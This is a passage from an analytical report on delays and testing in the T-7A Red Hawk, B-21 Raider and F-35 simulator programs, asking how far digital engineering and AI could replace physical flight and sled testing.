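The production decision slipped several times. In 2021 the Air Force moved its internal target from late 2022 to the summer of 2023, citing unfinished design work and pandemic shortages. In June 2022 it said it would also miss the original deadline of December 2023, and it later set a new target of February 2025, with an extra year allowed. Approval came in April 2026, 28 months after the original deadline and more than seven and a half years after the contract. As late as 2021 the program had expected to start production within five years, compared with six for the F-35A, a far more complicated fighter.

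In 2023, GAO also described the trainer as nearly ten years late. That figure is a poor measure of digital engineering because it counts from a 2010 estimate, made before the Air Force had chosen a design, and includes delays caused by the service's own decisions about money and priorities.

Delays have left developmental testing no closer to its scheduled end than it was in January 2023. At that time, the testing had 19 months left. In July 2026, by the dates in GAO's annual assessment, most of it had 21 months left. Boeing's 2023 plan allowed little or no time for failed tests, and the company was already flying much less than it intended. Between October 2019 and February 2023, it made 42% of the 794 test flights it had planned, because of weather, maintenance and operating problems. It had to borrow parts from one prototype to keep the other flying.

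GAO attributes more recent delays mainly to extra engineering analysis, software that took longer than expected, and aircraft that could not fly because of shortages of maintenance staff and spare parts. AI could plausibly help with the first two. For example, according to a March 2026 Air Force and Boeing presentation described in Breaking Defense's *Inside the secret struggles of the Air Force's T-7 Red Hawk*, a backlog of analysis left testers without enough test points ready to fly. Clearing that backlog would allow more useful flights, provided the aircraft had the necessary parts.

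### An ejection seat that failed its safety standard

The escape system has delayed the T-7A the longest. When a pilot ejects, an explosive cord shatters the canopy, small rockets drive the seat out, and software controls when the parachute opens. To test the system, the Air Force mounts a cockpit on a rocket sled at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, straps instrumented manikins into both seats, and ejects them at high speed.

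Qualification began in January 2021, and the Air Force expected it to take about a year, according to Hicks in *846th Test Squadron qualifies vital new ejection system*. The sled runs revealed problems at every step of the ejection. The exploding cord raised the cockpit pressure enough to cause a concussion in more than 20% of escapes, when the limit was 5%. Large pieces of canopy stuck to the manikins as they ejected and could have injured a pilot or set the seat spinning. If the seat was out of line when the parachute opened, the jerk could injure or kill its occupant.

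The risks were greater for smaller people. A Boeing official told Breaking Defense (2023) that this was basic physics, because the same rocket accelerates a light pilot more than a heavy one. Engineers can calculate that effect easily, but concussions were harder to predict because there was little test data on brain injuries from a pressure wave in an enclosed space and few methods for assessing them. The Air Force had also tightened its standard in 2016, the year the prototypes flew, by adding the 5% limit on moderate injuries such as concussion. Engineers would still have needed data on how much pressure a brain can withstand, even if a more powerful computer had modelled the cockpit pressure in finer detail.

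Engineers had coiled the cord directly over the pilot's head to break the canopy into small pieces, but this concentrated the blast where it was most dangerous to the pilot. In February 2023 the Air Force tried a cord with less explosive. The pressure fell considerably, but large fragments still stuck to the manikins. An AI system could search many cord layouts for a better compromise between blast pressure and fragment size, if it had a sound model of how the canopy breaks and what the blast does to a person.

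Part of the delay was contractual. The February 2023 test came fifteen months after the previous one, although the Air Force wanted to run one every three months. Program officials blamed this partly on a dispute with Boeing over how to apply the injury standard. The Air Force then gave Boeing a $9 million contract to study improvements, which paid for four sled tests. Meanwhile, it would not let its own pilots fly the aircraft, so the dispute over one component kept the government from starting flight tests of the whole aircraft.

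In a sled test at 450 knots on 16 April 2025, a redesigned canopy system and a new seat sequencer, which times the steps of an ejection, met all their objectives. The manikins representing lighter and heavier pilots both stayed safe, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *T-7A Red Hawk Completes Successful Escape System Sled Test*. Comoglio (2026), in *US Air Force Completes Final T-7A Red Hawk Escape System Sled Test*, reported on 6 November that the final sled test simulated an ejection at 550 knots. Air pressure on the pilot rises with the square of speed, so it was about 50% higher in this test than at 450 knots. The test moved the system towards final qualification, nearly six years after the sled tests began.

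Testers found another canopy problem when they fired a thawed four-pound chicken at the cockpit. High-speed cameras showed that a bird strike could endanger the pilot, so Boeing replaced a mostly aluminium arch with titanium and strengthened the blast shield, according to Aviation Week.

### Rolling at high angles of attack

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The Air Force wants the T-7A to remain highly manoeuvrable at 25 degrees, so that students can practise flying like fighter pilots. In early test flights at high angles, the prototype rolled from side to side without a command from the pilot, a problem called wing rock.

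In ordinary flight, a wing that drops meets the air at a steeper angle, which gives it more lift and slows the roll. Close to a stall, a steeper angle can reduce lift instead, so the roll builds up. By then the air has also begun to break away from the wing in an unsteady pattern that small details of the aircraft's shape can change. An engineer on the program told GAO that neither wind tunnels nor computer models predict an aircraft's behaviour well in these conditions. Of the three faults, this one most clearly involved physics that the models did not capture well enough.

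Boeing regarded the early discovery of wing rock as a success for its digital methods. In Boeing's *T-7A Red Hawk, straight and level* (2021), Paul Niewald, who ran the program, credited those methods with getting production-like aircraft into the air early. Without them, he said, the company would probably have found the fault two years later. Engineers tried a software fix in digital models before loading it onto an aircraft in June 2021. Aviation Week's *T-7A 'Wing Rock' Fixed, But Production Delays Continue* reported that by September, after several flights, Boeing considered the problem solved.

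It was too early to say that all the problems at high angles of attack had been solved. In 2023 Boeing planned to finish the flight control software by the middle of that year, but Air Force experts expected it to need another five or six versions, each taking about six months, because harder flights would expose more faults. A version delivered at the end of 2024 brought full functionality and critical fixes, but in 2026 Boeing still expected to need five more releases of the aircraft's software before pilots had a usable initial version. Testing at high angles of attack was still under way when the Air Force approved production.

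Eden, writing in Aerospace Testing International, says that modern flight tests generally confirm what the models predicted, and that a digital design makes problems such as the T-7A's wing rock easier to fix. The wing-rock episode supports the second claim better than the first, because the model helped engineers choose a remedy only after a flight had revealed the problem. Such help shortens the redesign stage of the test-and-fix loop, but engineers still have to fly the aircraft to find the fault.

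The Air Force gave conflicting accounts of whether wing rock delayed the program. In June 2021 its press office listed the problem among the reasons for the production slip, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Readies Fix For T-7A Wing Rock, Narrows Schedule Slip*. Air Force and Boeing officials then said it had not contributed to the slip. The later rounds of software are better evidence that high-angle flight has slowed the program.

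Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, cited the T-7A in May 2023 as an example of how people had "over-hyped" digital design. He said digital engineering is very efficient compared with paper documents but does not show how an unfamiliar design will behave. "You end up having to do testing just as we always had," he said, according to Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says*. A Boeing spokesperson replied that discoveries during testing are standard when a company develops a new aircraft.

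### Leaking panels and missing supplier data

The T-7A's outside access panels also do not seal properly, so water could get in and damage the systems behind them. According to Breaking Defense's June 2026 investigation, the Air Force had to tape up an aircraft for climate tests, and pilots could not fly it in rain. The Air Force planned to evaluate a fix that summer.

The physics of a leaking panel is well understood, but a digital model can show a panel and its seal in the right place without showing whether the real seal stays tight. Boeing could have looked for leaks with a more detailed model of the joint, but spraying the aircraft with water is simpler and more reliable. It is unclear from public accounts whether the panels leak because of their design or because of how workers make and fit them.

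Brigadier General Matthew Leard, who directs plans for the Air Force's training command, defended accepting the aircraft with this restriction. He said waiting for the fix would have delayed certifying two to four pilots, and he thought it better to start training them.

A more serious problem is missing data on critical safety items, parts whose failure could kill someone or cause major damage. Because of this gap, the first 82 aircraft will fly with a "serious" airworthiness risk, the second-highest level, according to an internal Air Force presentation from August 2025. Boeing did not ensure that its agreements with suppliers included the critical characteristics of these parts, which inspectors need to judge whether a part meets its specification, why it might fail and when to inspect it. The Air Force expects Boeing to build the 82 aircraft by 2031.

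Unlike the rain problem, this one can't be contained by a simple flight restriction, because no one knows which part might fail or under what conditions. Two people familiar with the program told Breaking Defense that a grounding was more likely than a crash. More test flights would help only a little, because even if a part worked perfectly for hundreds of hours, the Air Force would still not know whether the next copy from the same supplier met the specification.

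Rodney Stevens, the Air Force official in charge of training programs, confirmed the risk but called such problems "not uncommon". His staff plan to assess individual manufacturers and lower the rating as data come in. Leard stressed that the rating reflects a lack of information and that there is no evidence the parts are dangerous. The engine, for example, is a proven model that also powers the Navy's F/A-18. Boeing said it "will not forgo safety or quality" and that its current work with the Air Force would reduce future risk.

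These gaps are surprising in an aircraft known for its digital design. Jackson credits a "digital thread" for the quick first flight, but GAO found that the program uses a digital model and has no plans for a digital thread or a digital twin. GAO also found that both were rare in the other programs it surveyed. Jackson and GAO can both be right if Boeing has linked design data that it does not share with the Air Force in a usable form. In January 2023, more than three years after the contractual deadline, Boeing had delivered about a third of the required parts list. Government inspectors had also counted over 8,000 differences between the five test aircraft and their contract specifications.

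One person with direct knowledge of the program told Breaking Defense that the Air Force had "no digital anything" for the T-7. Stevens disagreed, saying that digital tools had sped up the design and made the new assembly method possible. The missing data would also matter for AI, because software that plans maintenance or predicts failures needs a record of which parts are on each aircraft. Buyers can get that record cheaply only if they require it from suppliers at the start.

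### The case for building early

On 23 April 2026 the Air Force approved low-rate production and a $219 million contract for the first 14 aircraft, with spares, support equipment and training, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force greenlights T-7A Red Hawk for production following Milestone C* (2026). DOT&E expected developmental testing to end in late 2027 (fiscal 2028), and GAO has since given later dates, shown in the table. Production will therefore overlap with testing for at least a year and a half, an arrangement called concurrency that the Air Force chose deliberately.

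Stevens told Luckenbaugh (2026), in *Air Force Puts Jet Trainer into Production While Developmental Testing Continues*, that the Air Force would normally finish developmental testing before starting production, but that doing so would have delayed the trainer even further. The T-38 is wearing out. After one crashed in Alabama on 12 May, the Air Force grounded the fleet for nine days. Leard argued that the T-7A could already do roughly what a T-38 can, so waiting for abilities that students did not yet need made little sense. Starting early gives mechanics and instructors time to learn the aircraft, and Leard estimated the gain at a year to a year and a half.

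This explains why initial capability has slipped by only about a year and a half since 2018, while full-rate production has slipped by at least three years. So far, incomplete testing has restricted how pilots may fly the T-7A more than it has delayed the aircraft's arrival. Under the current plan, instructors start flying with restrictions, and students follow in spring 2028, before the Air Force has tested the aircraft's full range of speeds and manoeuvres.

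Students are the least able to cope with surprises, however, even with an instructor in the back seat. One of Breaking Defense's sources was frightened by the idea of overloading new pilots in an aircraft whose limits testers had not fully explored. DOT&E notes, for example, that a student might accidentally exceed the flight manual's limit of 0.95 times the speed of sound. The contract does not require a supersonic trainer, but DOT&E wants tests up to 1.05 times the speed of sound before operational testing begins, and the program office has been working with Boeing to add them to the contract.

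### What early production can cost

The main financial risk of concurrency is that a test will reveal a fault in aircraft that the factory has already built. If the factory builds r aircraft a month, and t months pass between the start of deliveries and the arrival of a fix on the production line, then

refit bill = r × t × c

where c is the cost of changing each aircraft. Suppose that early production gains 18 months, the factory delivers one aircraft a month, a fix reaches the line after 24 months, and each refit costs $1 million. The bill is $24 million, or about $1.3 million for every month gained. The table changes one assumption at a time. All its figures are invented.

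| Illustration | Aircraft a month (r) | Months before the fix (t) | Aircraft to refit | Cost of each refit (c) | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 24 | 24 | $1 million | $24 million |
| Factory works twice as fast | 2 | 24 | 48 | $1 million | $48 million |
| Fix arrives a year sooner | 1 | 12 | 12 | $1 million | $12 million |
| Fault needs only new software | 1 | 24 | 24 | $20,000 | $0.5 million |
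| Fault lies in the structure | 1 | 24 | 24 | $5 million | $120 million |

AI could lower the bill by helping engineers find and fix faults sooner, so that fewer aircraft would need changes. It could also raise the bill if it sped up production but not testing, because more aircraft would be built with a fault before testing revealed it.

Whether 18 months are worth $24 million depends on how the Air Force would use the aircraft in that time. It has been using fighters for some training that the T-38 cannot provide. An F-22 costs about $85,000 an hour to fly, against an estimated $10,000 for a T-7A, so moving about 320 hours of training from the F-22 to the T-7A would save $24 million. Replacing T-38 hours would save nothing, because the T-38 costs only about $9,000 an hour, but it would reduce the Air Force's dependence on an ageing fleet. By 2023 the Air Force had already spent nearly $300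 million to keep the worst T-38s in service.

In 2018 GAO found that the F-35 program would need an additional $1.4 billion to refit aircraft because it had built them before finishing the tests. Lockheed Martin had delivered roughly 300 F-35s by then, so the average was about $4.7 million each, or around 5% of the price of a new one. At the same percentage, refitting the T-7As in the first production contract would cost $11 million, and refitting 82 aircraft at the same price per aircraft would cost about $64 million.

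That is a rough guide at best, because the F-35 is a stealth fighter with far more complicated electronics, and the $1.4 billion excludes the training and missions lost while aircraft are in the workshop. T-7A program officials do not expect large changes to the airframe, and they told GAO in 2023 that concurrency had not yet raised their costs. They may be right if the remaining faults are mostly in software, but a fault found late in the structural tests would be much more expensive to fix.

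Some of the expense may fall on Boeing, which agreed to fixed prices and has lost $3.2 billion on the program. The company had already accepted some of this risk in 2022 by starting to make parts before the Air Force had ordered any production aircraft, in order to keep its suppliers busy and control costs. Government inspectors had no production contract to check the parts against, and it took until September 2023 to agree on how to monitor the work.

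### Approving one lot at a time

The Air Force is limiting its risk by approving each of the first three production lots separately. It plans to decide on the second lot in spring 2027 and the third in the first quarter of 2028. Officials use a scorecard covering performance, airworthiness, reliability and logistics, and they can buy fewer aircraft than planned, or none, if the tests go badly. This keeps the number of affected aircraft in the refit formula from growing automatically while a fault remains unsolved.

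Small early lots can also uncover faults that don't show up in test aircraft. Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute told Luckenbaugh that new aircraft often turn out to have parts that wear out sooner than expected, as well as minor design and quality problems. She considers the cautious start sensible but wants a large multi-year order as soon as production is stable.

The approvals come too early to remove most of the risk. The Air Force requested money for 23 aircraft in the second lot, which would bring the total to 37. It plans to decide on them in spring 2027, but GAO expects even the tests of initial capabilities to last until that summer. Those tests should be over by the third decision, and most of the full developmental program is due to finish soon afterwards, so the later decisions can draw on much better evidence than the first two. Because the aircraft are built after they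 are ordered, Boeing could still make some fixes to the second lot on the production line, which usually costs less than refitting an aircraft after delivery.

GAO warned in July that the Air Force had limited test information when it committed to production. The program office replied that it was checking the aircraft against set criteria before each purchase, and that the risk of a hardware redesign was low. GAO had asked in 2023 for a schedule analysis that included the risk from concurrency. It reported that by May 2025 the Air Force had identified some of the risks but had not shown how they affected its master schedule. Stevens acknowledged in July 2026 that testers might still find something that would require changes to finished aircraft, but said his office had prepared for that possibility (McDonald, 2026, *T-7A Red Hawk full-rate production delays will not affect LRIP timeline*).

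The program is also trying to get more out of each flight. On 25 June, developmental and operational testers flew together for the first time (Ryan, 2026, *T-7A Completes First Joint Test Sortie*). By the end of September, the Air Force had linked a T-7A in flight with its ground simulators (Singsit, 2026, *AETC links T-7A aircraft and simulators in first live-virtual flight test*). GAO had not expected testing of the complete linked system until July 2027, nearly three years later than first planned. In mid-November the trainer had still not formally entered service, which *Too easy to fly?* (Seck, 2026) said could happen as soon as 2027.

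## The B-21 bomber and its maker's claims for digital engineering

Northrop Grumman is building the B-21 Raider, a stealth bomber that will replace the US Air Force's B-1s and B-2s. The company and the Air Force make the strongest public case that digital engineering can shorten physical testing. They say that flights have matched the computer models, that the software needed only one change in its first year of flight tests, and that the test team finished one block of work in 73 days instead of 180. Most of these figures come from company announcements, and the Air Force keeps secret the test data that could confirm or refute them.

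### Eleven years from contract to first weapon release

The table shows how long the program has taken. For the refuelling and the operational pilot's flight, it uses the dates of the announcements.

| Event | Date | Years since contract | Years since first flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development contract | October 2015 | 0 | – |
| First flight | 10 November 2023 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Second test aircraft arrives | 11 September 2025 | 9.9 | 1.8 |
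| Refuelling from a tanker | 14 April 2026 | 10.5 | 2.4 |
| Operational test pilot aboard | 11 June 2026 | 10.6 | 2.6 |
| First weapon release | Early November 2026 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| First bombers at Ellsworth Air Force Base | Planned for 2027 | 11.2–12.2 | 3.1–4.1 |

If the bomber enters service in 2027, it will have taken 11 to 12 years, close to the average of just over 12 that GAO found for major programs. Eight of those years came before the first flight. Even if flight testing had taken no time, the program would have been only 1.4 to 1.5 times faster. AI might save more time in the first eight years, but those years included setting up a production line and testing equipment as well as design.

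The B-2, also from Northrop, first flew in July 1989, and the first operational one reached its base 53 months later, in December 1993. The B-21 should take 38 to 50 months to get from first flight to the same milestone. That is three to 15 months less, and the B-21's designers had the B-2 to learn from.

Trevithick (2026), in *B-21 Raider Has Released Its First Weapon*, calls it "clearly an aggressive ask" for the B-21 to go from its first weapon release to initial operational capability within a year with only two aircraft known to be flying. The bomber will also need years of further evaluation before it can carry nuclear weapons, according to Army Recognition's *US B-21 Raider stealth bomber passed critical flight test campaign* (2026).

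### Testing the electronics on another aircraft

Before the B-21 flew, Northrop had tested its production hardware, software and sensors in the air. A flying test bed made more than 200 flights, totalling over 1,000 hours, according to a company release reproduced in EDR Magazine's *Northrop Grumman B-21 highlights strong performance through innovative technology* (2025). A flying test bed, or surrogate, is an existing aircraft modified to carry a new aircraft's equipment. It exposes the electronics to real vibration, weather and radio interference, which a laboratory can only imitate. If the new software crashes, the surrogate's own controls keep it flying. But its shape differs from the bomber's, so engineers can't use it to test how the bomber handles, how well it hides from radar or how a bomb leaves its bay.

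The tests on the test bed were physical, although Northrop presents it as part of its "digital ecosystem". They let engineers go through some rounds of testing and fixing on a cheaper aircraft while the factory was still building the bomber. Developers of an AI-designed weapon could do the same once its electronics were built.

Tom Jones, who runs Northrop's aircraft business, credits the laboratories and the test bed for his team making only one software change in the first year of flight tests. The T-7A, by contrast, still needed five more software releases in 2026. However, the first B-21 mainly tested handling and widened the range of speeds and altitudes at which the bomber could fly. Testing of weapons and mission systems was left largely to the second aircraft, which arrived almost two years after the first flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Second B-21 Will Be Used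 to Test Weapons and Mission Systems*. Jones did not say how many separate fixes the one change contained, or how many known faults the team had put off fixing.

The same release says Northrop halved the time it takes to certify software "in the lab". It doesn't give the old or new time, or say whether the comparison is with the B-2, another program or the company's own forecast. The effect also depends on how much of an update's schedule is laboratory certification. If certification took two months of a six-month update, halving it would save one month, or 17% of the total.

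Northrop gives a clearer baseline for its analysis of flight data, saying that its engineers used to need days of processing after a flight to check the aircraft's performance and now check it during the flight. The team has flown several times in one week, which would be hard if each flight had to wait for days of analysis. This is a plausible gain from digital tools, though Northrop has not published how often the bomber flies on average.

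### Predictions that the aircraft beat

In September 2024, ten months after the B-21's first flight, Northrop Grumman (2024) announced that model predictions were matching flight data. Its test pilot Chris Moss said the bomber handled "better than expected" based on the simulator, and he took this as proof that the models were accurate. A year later the company said ground test results "consistently outperform" the models' predictions.

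An aircraft that performs better than predicted is good news for the Air Force, but it is weaker evidence for the model than one that performs as predicted. Suppose a model predicts that a wingtip will bend 100 centimetres under a certain load, give or take five. A measurement of 98 would support the model, but 85 would show that the model was wrong and that the wing is stiffer than expected, and perhaps heavier than necessary. Engineers often make cautious predictions on purpose, for instance by assuming the weakest material a supplier might deliver. Beating such a prediction shows that the structure is safe, but not that the model is precise enough to replace a test.

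Andrew Hunter, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, said the bomber's flight tests were also "helping us learn about the unique characteristics of this platform", according to the U.S. Air Force's *B-21 Raider continues flight test, production*. He did not say which of these the models had missed.

The Air Force made the newest claim on 13 November, when it announced the bomber's first weapon release. It said the test had validated the bomber's digital models, and that thousands of hours of virtual modelling had let the team predict and refine the weapon's path before take-off. Cook (2026) points out in *New US B-21 Raider stealth bomber passes major weapons milestone* that the Air Force did not name the weapon. It also published neither the predicted path nor the measured one. One clean release is weak evidence about releases at other speeds and heights or with other weapons, because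 the air around the open bay may behave differently.

Northrop said on the same occasion that it had completed "lifetimes" of fatigue testing months ahead of schedule. It had started that work by September 2024 and was still testing a year later. So even on this program, it took at least a year to bend the airframe with jacks through its simulated lifetimes. The testing did not delay the flights, because the company used a separate airframe for it.

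### The 180-day plan

On 7 May 2026, Northrop posted on X that the joint test team had finished a 180-day test plan in 73 days, "securing $11.8B with half the missions". The post does not give the plan's scope, the start date of the 73 days or the number of aircraft involved. Defence Blog's *Northrop Grumman reports B-21 test milestone as program accelerates* (2026) takes the $11.8 billion to be the value of contracts tied to the tests.

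"Half the missions" probably means that the team met all its objectives in half the planned number of flights. In that case, it finished 180/73, or about 2.5, times faster than planned. But it flew only about 1.2 times as often as planned (half of 180/73), so most of the gain came from needing fewer flights. Better models could explain that, since engineers may feel able to skip the speeds between two at which measurements match the prediction. Army Recognition suggests that the team combined several tests in one flight and needed less regression testing because the software had changed so little.

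Chomsky writes in *Northrop Grumman* that the team "completed half of the planned missions", which could also mean that the other half remained. In that case the team would have saved only 17 days, because half the plan should have taken 90. Northrop's wording fits the first reading better, but one more sentence would have removed the ambiguity and made clear what its models had achieved.

It would also help to know how much slack the plan contained. Planners allow for bad weather, breakdowns and repeated flights, and the T-7A made only 42% of its planned flights in its first few years. Chomsky reports that most B-21 flights end with the aircraft ready to fly again without repairs. A reliable aircraft could beat a cautious plan by a wide margin whether or not its models were good.

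Even on the generous reading, the plan covered only one block of work. That block took 73 days, or 8% of the time between the first flight and the announcement. The 107 days saved are few compared with the three to four years between first flight and service. Northrop has not published planned and actual times for the other blocks, some of which may have run late.

### Other reasons for the pace

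A second aircraft explains part of the recent progress. Within 14 months of its arrival at Edwards Air Force Base in California, where the Air Force tests the bomber, the two aircraft had between them refuelled from a tanker, carried an operational tester and released a weapon. The Air Force said the second aircraft would allow it to move on to testing mission systems and weapons. Northrop also built both aircraft on the production line with production tools, so their test results, unlike those from the T-7A's prototypes, should apply to the aircraft that squadrons will fly. Digital design may have made it easier to build them this way, but doing so was also a decision to spend more at the start.

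Operational testers have also joined earlier than usual. In *Operational Pilot Flies B-21 as Top General Pushes Urgency*, Paoli quotes the commander of the operational test detachment at Edwards as saying that "we've never done that so early in a program". In most programs, developmental testers finish most of their work before operational testers start. In combined testing, both groups plan flights together and share the data, so one flight can show whether a radar meets its specification and whether a crew can use it in a mission. Operational pilots can also object to a confusing display while it is still cheap to change. The Aviationist's *Operational and Developmental Test Pilots Fly Together on B-21 Raider* (2026) notes that the F-15EX fighter used a similar approach first, on a different timeline.

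Combined testing probably contributed little to the 73-day plan, because the Air Force announced the first combined test flight a month after Northrop's post. Even with better planning, if the software changes substantially after an early flight, operational testers may have to repeat the mission on the version that squadrons will receive.

Money has probably helped speed up testing too. Northrop says it has invested more than $5 billion in digital engineering and manufacturing for the bomber, which few other programs could match. In February 2026, the Air Force agreed to spend $4.5 billion on raising production capacity by 25%. Aviation Week's *Northrop Discloses Sale Of Company-Owned B-21 Test Asset To U.S. Air Force* (2026) reports that most of that money will be spent between 2027 and 2029, so the deal can't explain the quick tests. Faster production will also mean that more bombers need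 refitting if testers find a fault late. Northrop's cost forecasts have been less reliable than it says its flight forecasts are. It took charges of $1.56 billion in January 2024 and $477 million in early 2025 because the first bombers would cost more to build than it had expected.

The B-21 resembles an aircraft Northrop already knew, and this is the explanation that matters most for AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-21 Raider* describes it as similar in shape to the B-2, with deeper engine inlets and more advanced stealth. Both are flying wings, which have no tail and are hard to control without computers. Before the B-21 flew, Northrop could check its models against more than thirty years of B-2 flight data. An unfamiliar shape proposed by AI would lack that advantage, as would an unfamiliar warhead.

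### What secrecy hides

The B-21 is a Special Access Program, a category with stricter secrecy than ordinary classified work. That status exempts key details from the Pentagon's normal disclosures about expensive weapons, according to Shephard Media's *B-21 still makes 'good progress' towards possible first flight this year*. GAO's July 2026 assessment excluded classified programs and did not assess the B-21 individually. Outsiders therefore have no independent public account like the one that revealed the T-7A's missed flights and late software, and they can't tell whether the bomber's "digital twin" would meet GAO's strict definition.

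In January 2024 an Air Force spokesperson declined even to say how many flights the B-21 had made, "for operational reasons", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With First Flight Achieved, Northrop Grumman Gets B-21 Production Contract*. The size of the flying test fleet is also uncertain. The Air Force had said that at least two more B-21s would be flying in 2026, according to Air Data News' *Two more B-21 bombers to fly in 2026*, but by mid-November the public knew of only two in total. The others may be late, or the Air Force may not have announced them.

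People with access to the secret data do speak well of the program. Trevithick writes that members of Congress and Air Force officials have consistently called it a model for staying on schedule and within budget. Their praise is some evidence that nothing has gone badly wrong, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from digital engineering, and the Air Force has an interest in defending its most important bomber. In March 2023, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall acknowledged that the first flight had slipped by a few months on the internal schedule, though not past the official deadline.

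To support the claims, Northrop would have to publish predictions recorded before each flight, with their margins of error, next to the measurements. It would have to include the misses and separate the results for structure, handling, software and weapon release, because a model can be good at one and poor at another. It could give each measurement as a percentage of the prediction, which would reveal much less about the bomber's real performance. Counts of the software faults found in the laboratory, on the test bed and on the bomber would show how many the earlier tests had caught. The most useful figures for judging AI would be how many planned flights the team cancelled because of the models' predictions and how often a later flight showed that a cancellation had been a mistake.

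## The F-35's combat simulator and the standards for trusting a simulation

Outsiders can't compare the B-21's models with its flights, but the Pentagon has published a detailed record of a simulator that replaced part of the F-35 stealth fighter's operational test. In this simulator, called the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), pilots fight battles that American test ranges cannot stage. The F-35 program expected the simulator to be ready by the end of 2017, but officials did not approve it for the test until September 2023.

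### Battles too large for the ranges

Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps, which want it to fight through modern air defences. The main part of operational testing began in December 2018. Pilots flew in groups of two, four and eight, and on some missions faced emulators, ground transmitters that imitate enemy radars. The ranges had only 16. According to DOT&E's report for fiscal 2020, the program began moving 13 of them from Nevada to a sea range in California in August 2019, and finished moving and upgrading them in April 2020. It needed them there for just four missions, which pilots flew in July.

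Derek Greer, who runs a simulation and test department for the Navy, said the threats on open ranges were too few and too simple to test the F-35 fully, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSE*. Pilots also avoid some tactics there because rivals could watch and learn from them. DOT&E considered the simulator the only adequate way to evaluate the aircraft, short of real combat against a comparable enemy.

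The test plan therefore included 64 simulated missions. In 11, pilots defended airspace against enemy aircraft, and in 22 they defended against cruise missiles. In the other 31, they fought enemy aircraft and also attacked ground targets and air defences.

Each pilot sits in a cockpit connected to "F-35-in-a-Box", Lockheed's digital model of the aircraft, which runs the same flight software as the real jet. Government software adds the weapons, the terrain and an enemy modelled on classified intelligence, and other pilots fly the enemy fighters. A program called GRID calculates in real time how radio and infrared signals travel past clouds, mountains and other aircraft. Using the jet's own software removes one source of error, but that software still receives calculated signals instead of real ones.

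### Eight years of work for three weeks of missions

Lockheed began developing the simulator, and in 2015 the program office handed the work to a government team at Patuxent River, a naval air station in Maryland. Each year after that, the completion date slipped by almost another year, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2021. The team had underestimated how hard it would be to connect so many models and prove that the result was accurate.

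Validating the F-35 simulator meant comparing it with flight test data, first part by part and then as a whole. GAO reported that in August 2020 the program office concluded that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35 and that testers could not use it until the team fixed it. DOT&E warned that without data from open-air flights, the simulator might mislead commanders and Congress. The program therefore needed real flights both to validate the simulator and for the rest of the operational test.

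In May 2021 a review by three research institutes concluded that the project needed more money and people. The schedule kept slipping until late 2022, when the operational testers proposed what AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre, calls a "non-traditional" approach. The testers joined the team checking the simulator and took over much of the project's management. Officials approved the simulator on 1 September 2023, and pilots flew the last of the 64 missions on 21 September.

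The missions took three weeks at most, after eight years of government work on the simulator. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2023, the approval came with limitations, and the team still had 65 known deficiencies to correct in the models of the F-35, the battlefield, and friendly and enemy forces. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds and judged that the test would be adequate.

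AI could plausibly have shortened those eight years, since much of the work was writing, connecting and correcting software. It could not have helped as much with the flight data, which had to come from instrumented aircraft on the ranges.

### The effect on production

In 2022, GAO reported that the decision on full-rate production was more than ten years later than first planned, largely because of the simulator. But the simulator was less than six years late when it was finished, so it can't explain the whole delay. The open-air tests were also incomplete until June 2021, because one missile shot had to wait for a software fix. After that, only the simulated missions remained, and the simulator alone held up completion of the test plan for about 27 months.

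The Pentagon announced on 12 March 2024 that it had approved full-rate production of the F-35, a month after DOT&E reported serious shortcomings in the aircraft, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report Noted F-35 Deficiencies A Month Before Full-Rate Pentagon Go Ahead*. The F-35 had by then been in service for nine years.

The missing approval did little to limit the number of aircraft. The Pentagon had been planning to buy up to 152 a year, close to the full rate. GAO projected 1,115 deliveries by the end of 2023, about a third of all planned F-35s, according to Defense News' *One-third of F-35s could be delivered before operational testing is complete*. The late simulator therefore mainly delayed evidence of how the F-35 would perform in its hardest battles. Any serious fault the missions exposed would already have been in hundreds of finished aircraft, which might then need refitting.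 The Air Force is taking the same risk with the T-7A.

### Keeping the model up to date

The simulator has to be updated whenever the aircraft changes, or testers will be flying a simulated F-35 that no longer matches the real one. The next operational tests need a model of newer F-35 software, which the team began installing in August 2024. In *F-35 Lightning II*, its report for fiscal 2025, DOT&E expected the checks to last through fiscal 2026 and approval to follow early in fiscal 2027, which began this October. The process would then have taken a little over two years from the start of installation, far less than the first version took. A second site, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, should have approval by September 2027. But the program had ordered only one aircraft model beyond the release due in 2026, which DOT&E called unacceptable.

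The JSE has become a popular training tool. In fiscal 2024, 820 F-35 pilots used it, and Greer said eight pilots could fight 20 enemy aircraft in it up to 12 times a day. Arranging even one such battle with real aircraft is expensive and difficult. In March 2025, Marine F-35 pilots trained there with Air Force F-22 pilots for the first time, according to the U.S. Navy. F-35 pilots have also used it to practise with simulated drone wingmen, as Seapower's *F-35 pilots, Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics in Joint Simulation Environment* (2026) reported in January. This lets the Navy work out tactics for a new aircraft before squadrons receive it.

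GAO argued in 2025 that the F-35 program could deliver upgrades faster if it made wider use of digital models and tested them in simulation. The program had already tried a similar approach, planning to cut flight testing by doing more in Lockheed's laboratories and simulators. DOT&E reported in 2021 that this had failed because those facilities could not reproduce realistic flight conditions or enough targets. A year earlier, DOT&E had advised other programs to study the F-35's early plans and their results if they were counting on digital twins to save time and money.

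### Approval for one stated use

The Pentagon's rules for accepting a simulation have three steps. Verification means checking that the program correctly computes what its developers specified. Validation means finding out how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is an authority's official decision that the model is acceptable for that use. These definitions come from the Department of Defense instruction *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), also known as DoDI 5000.61.

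A model can pass verification and fail validation. For example, if engineers wrongly assumed that every piece of a T-7A canopy flies clear of the pilot, a program could compute the consequences of that assumption correctly and still give wrong results.

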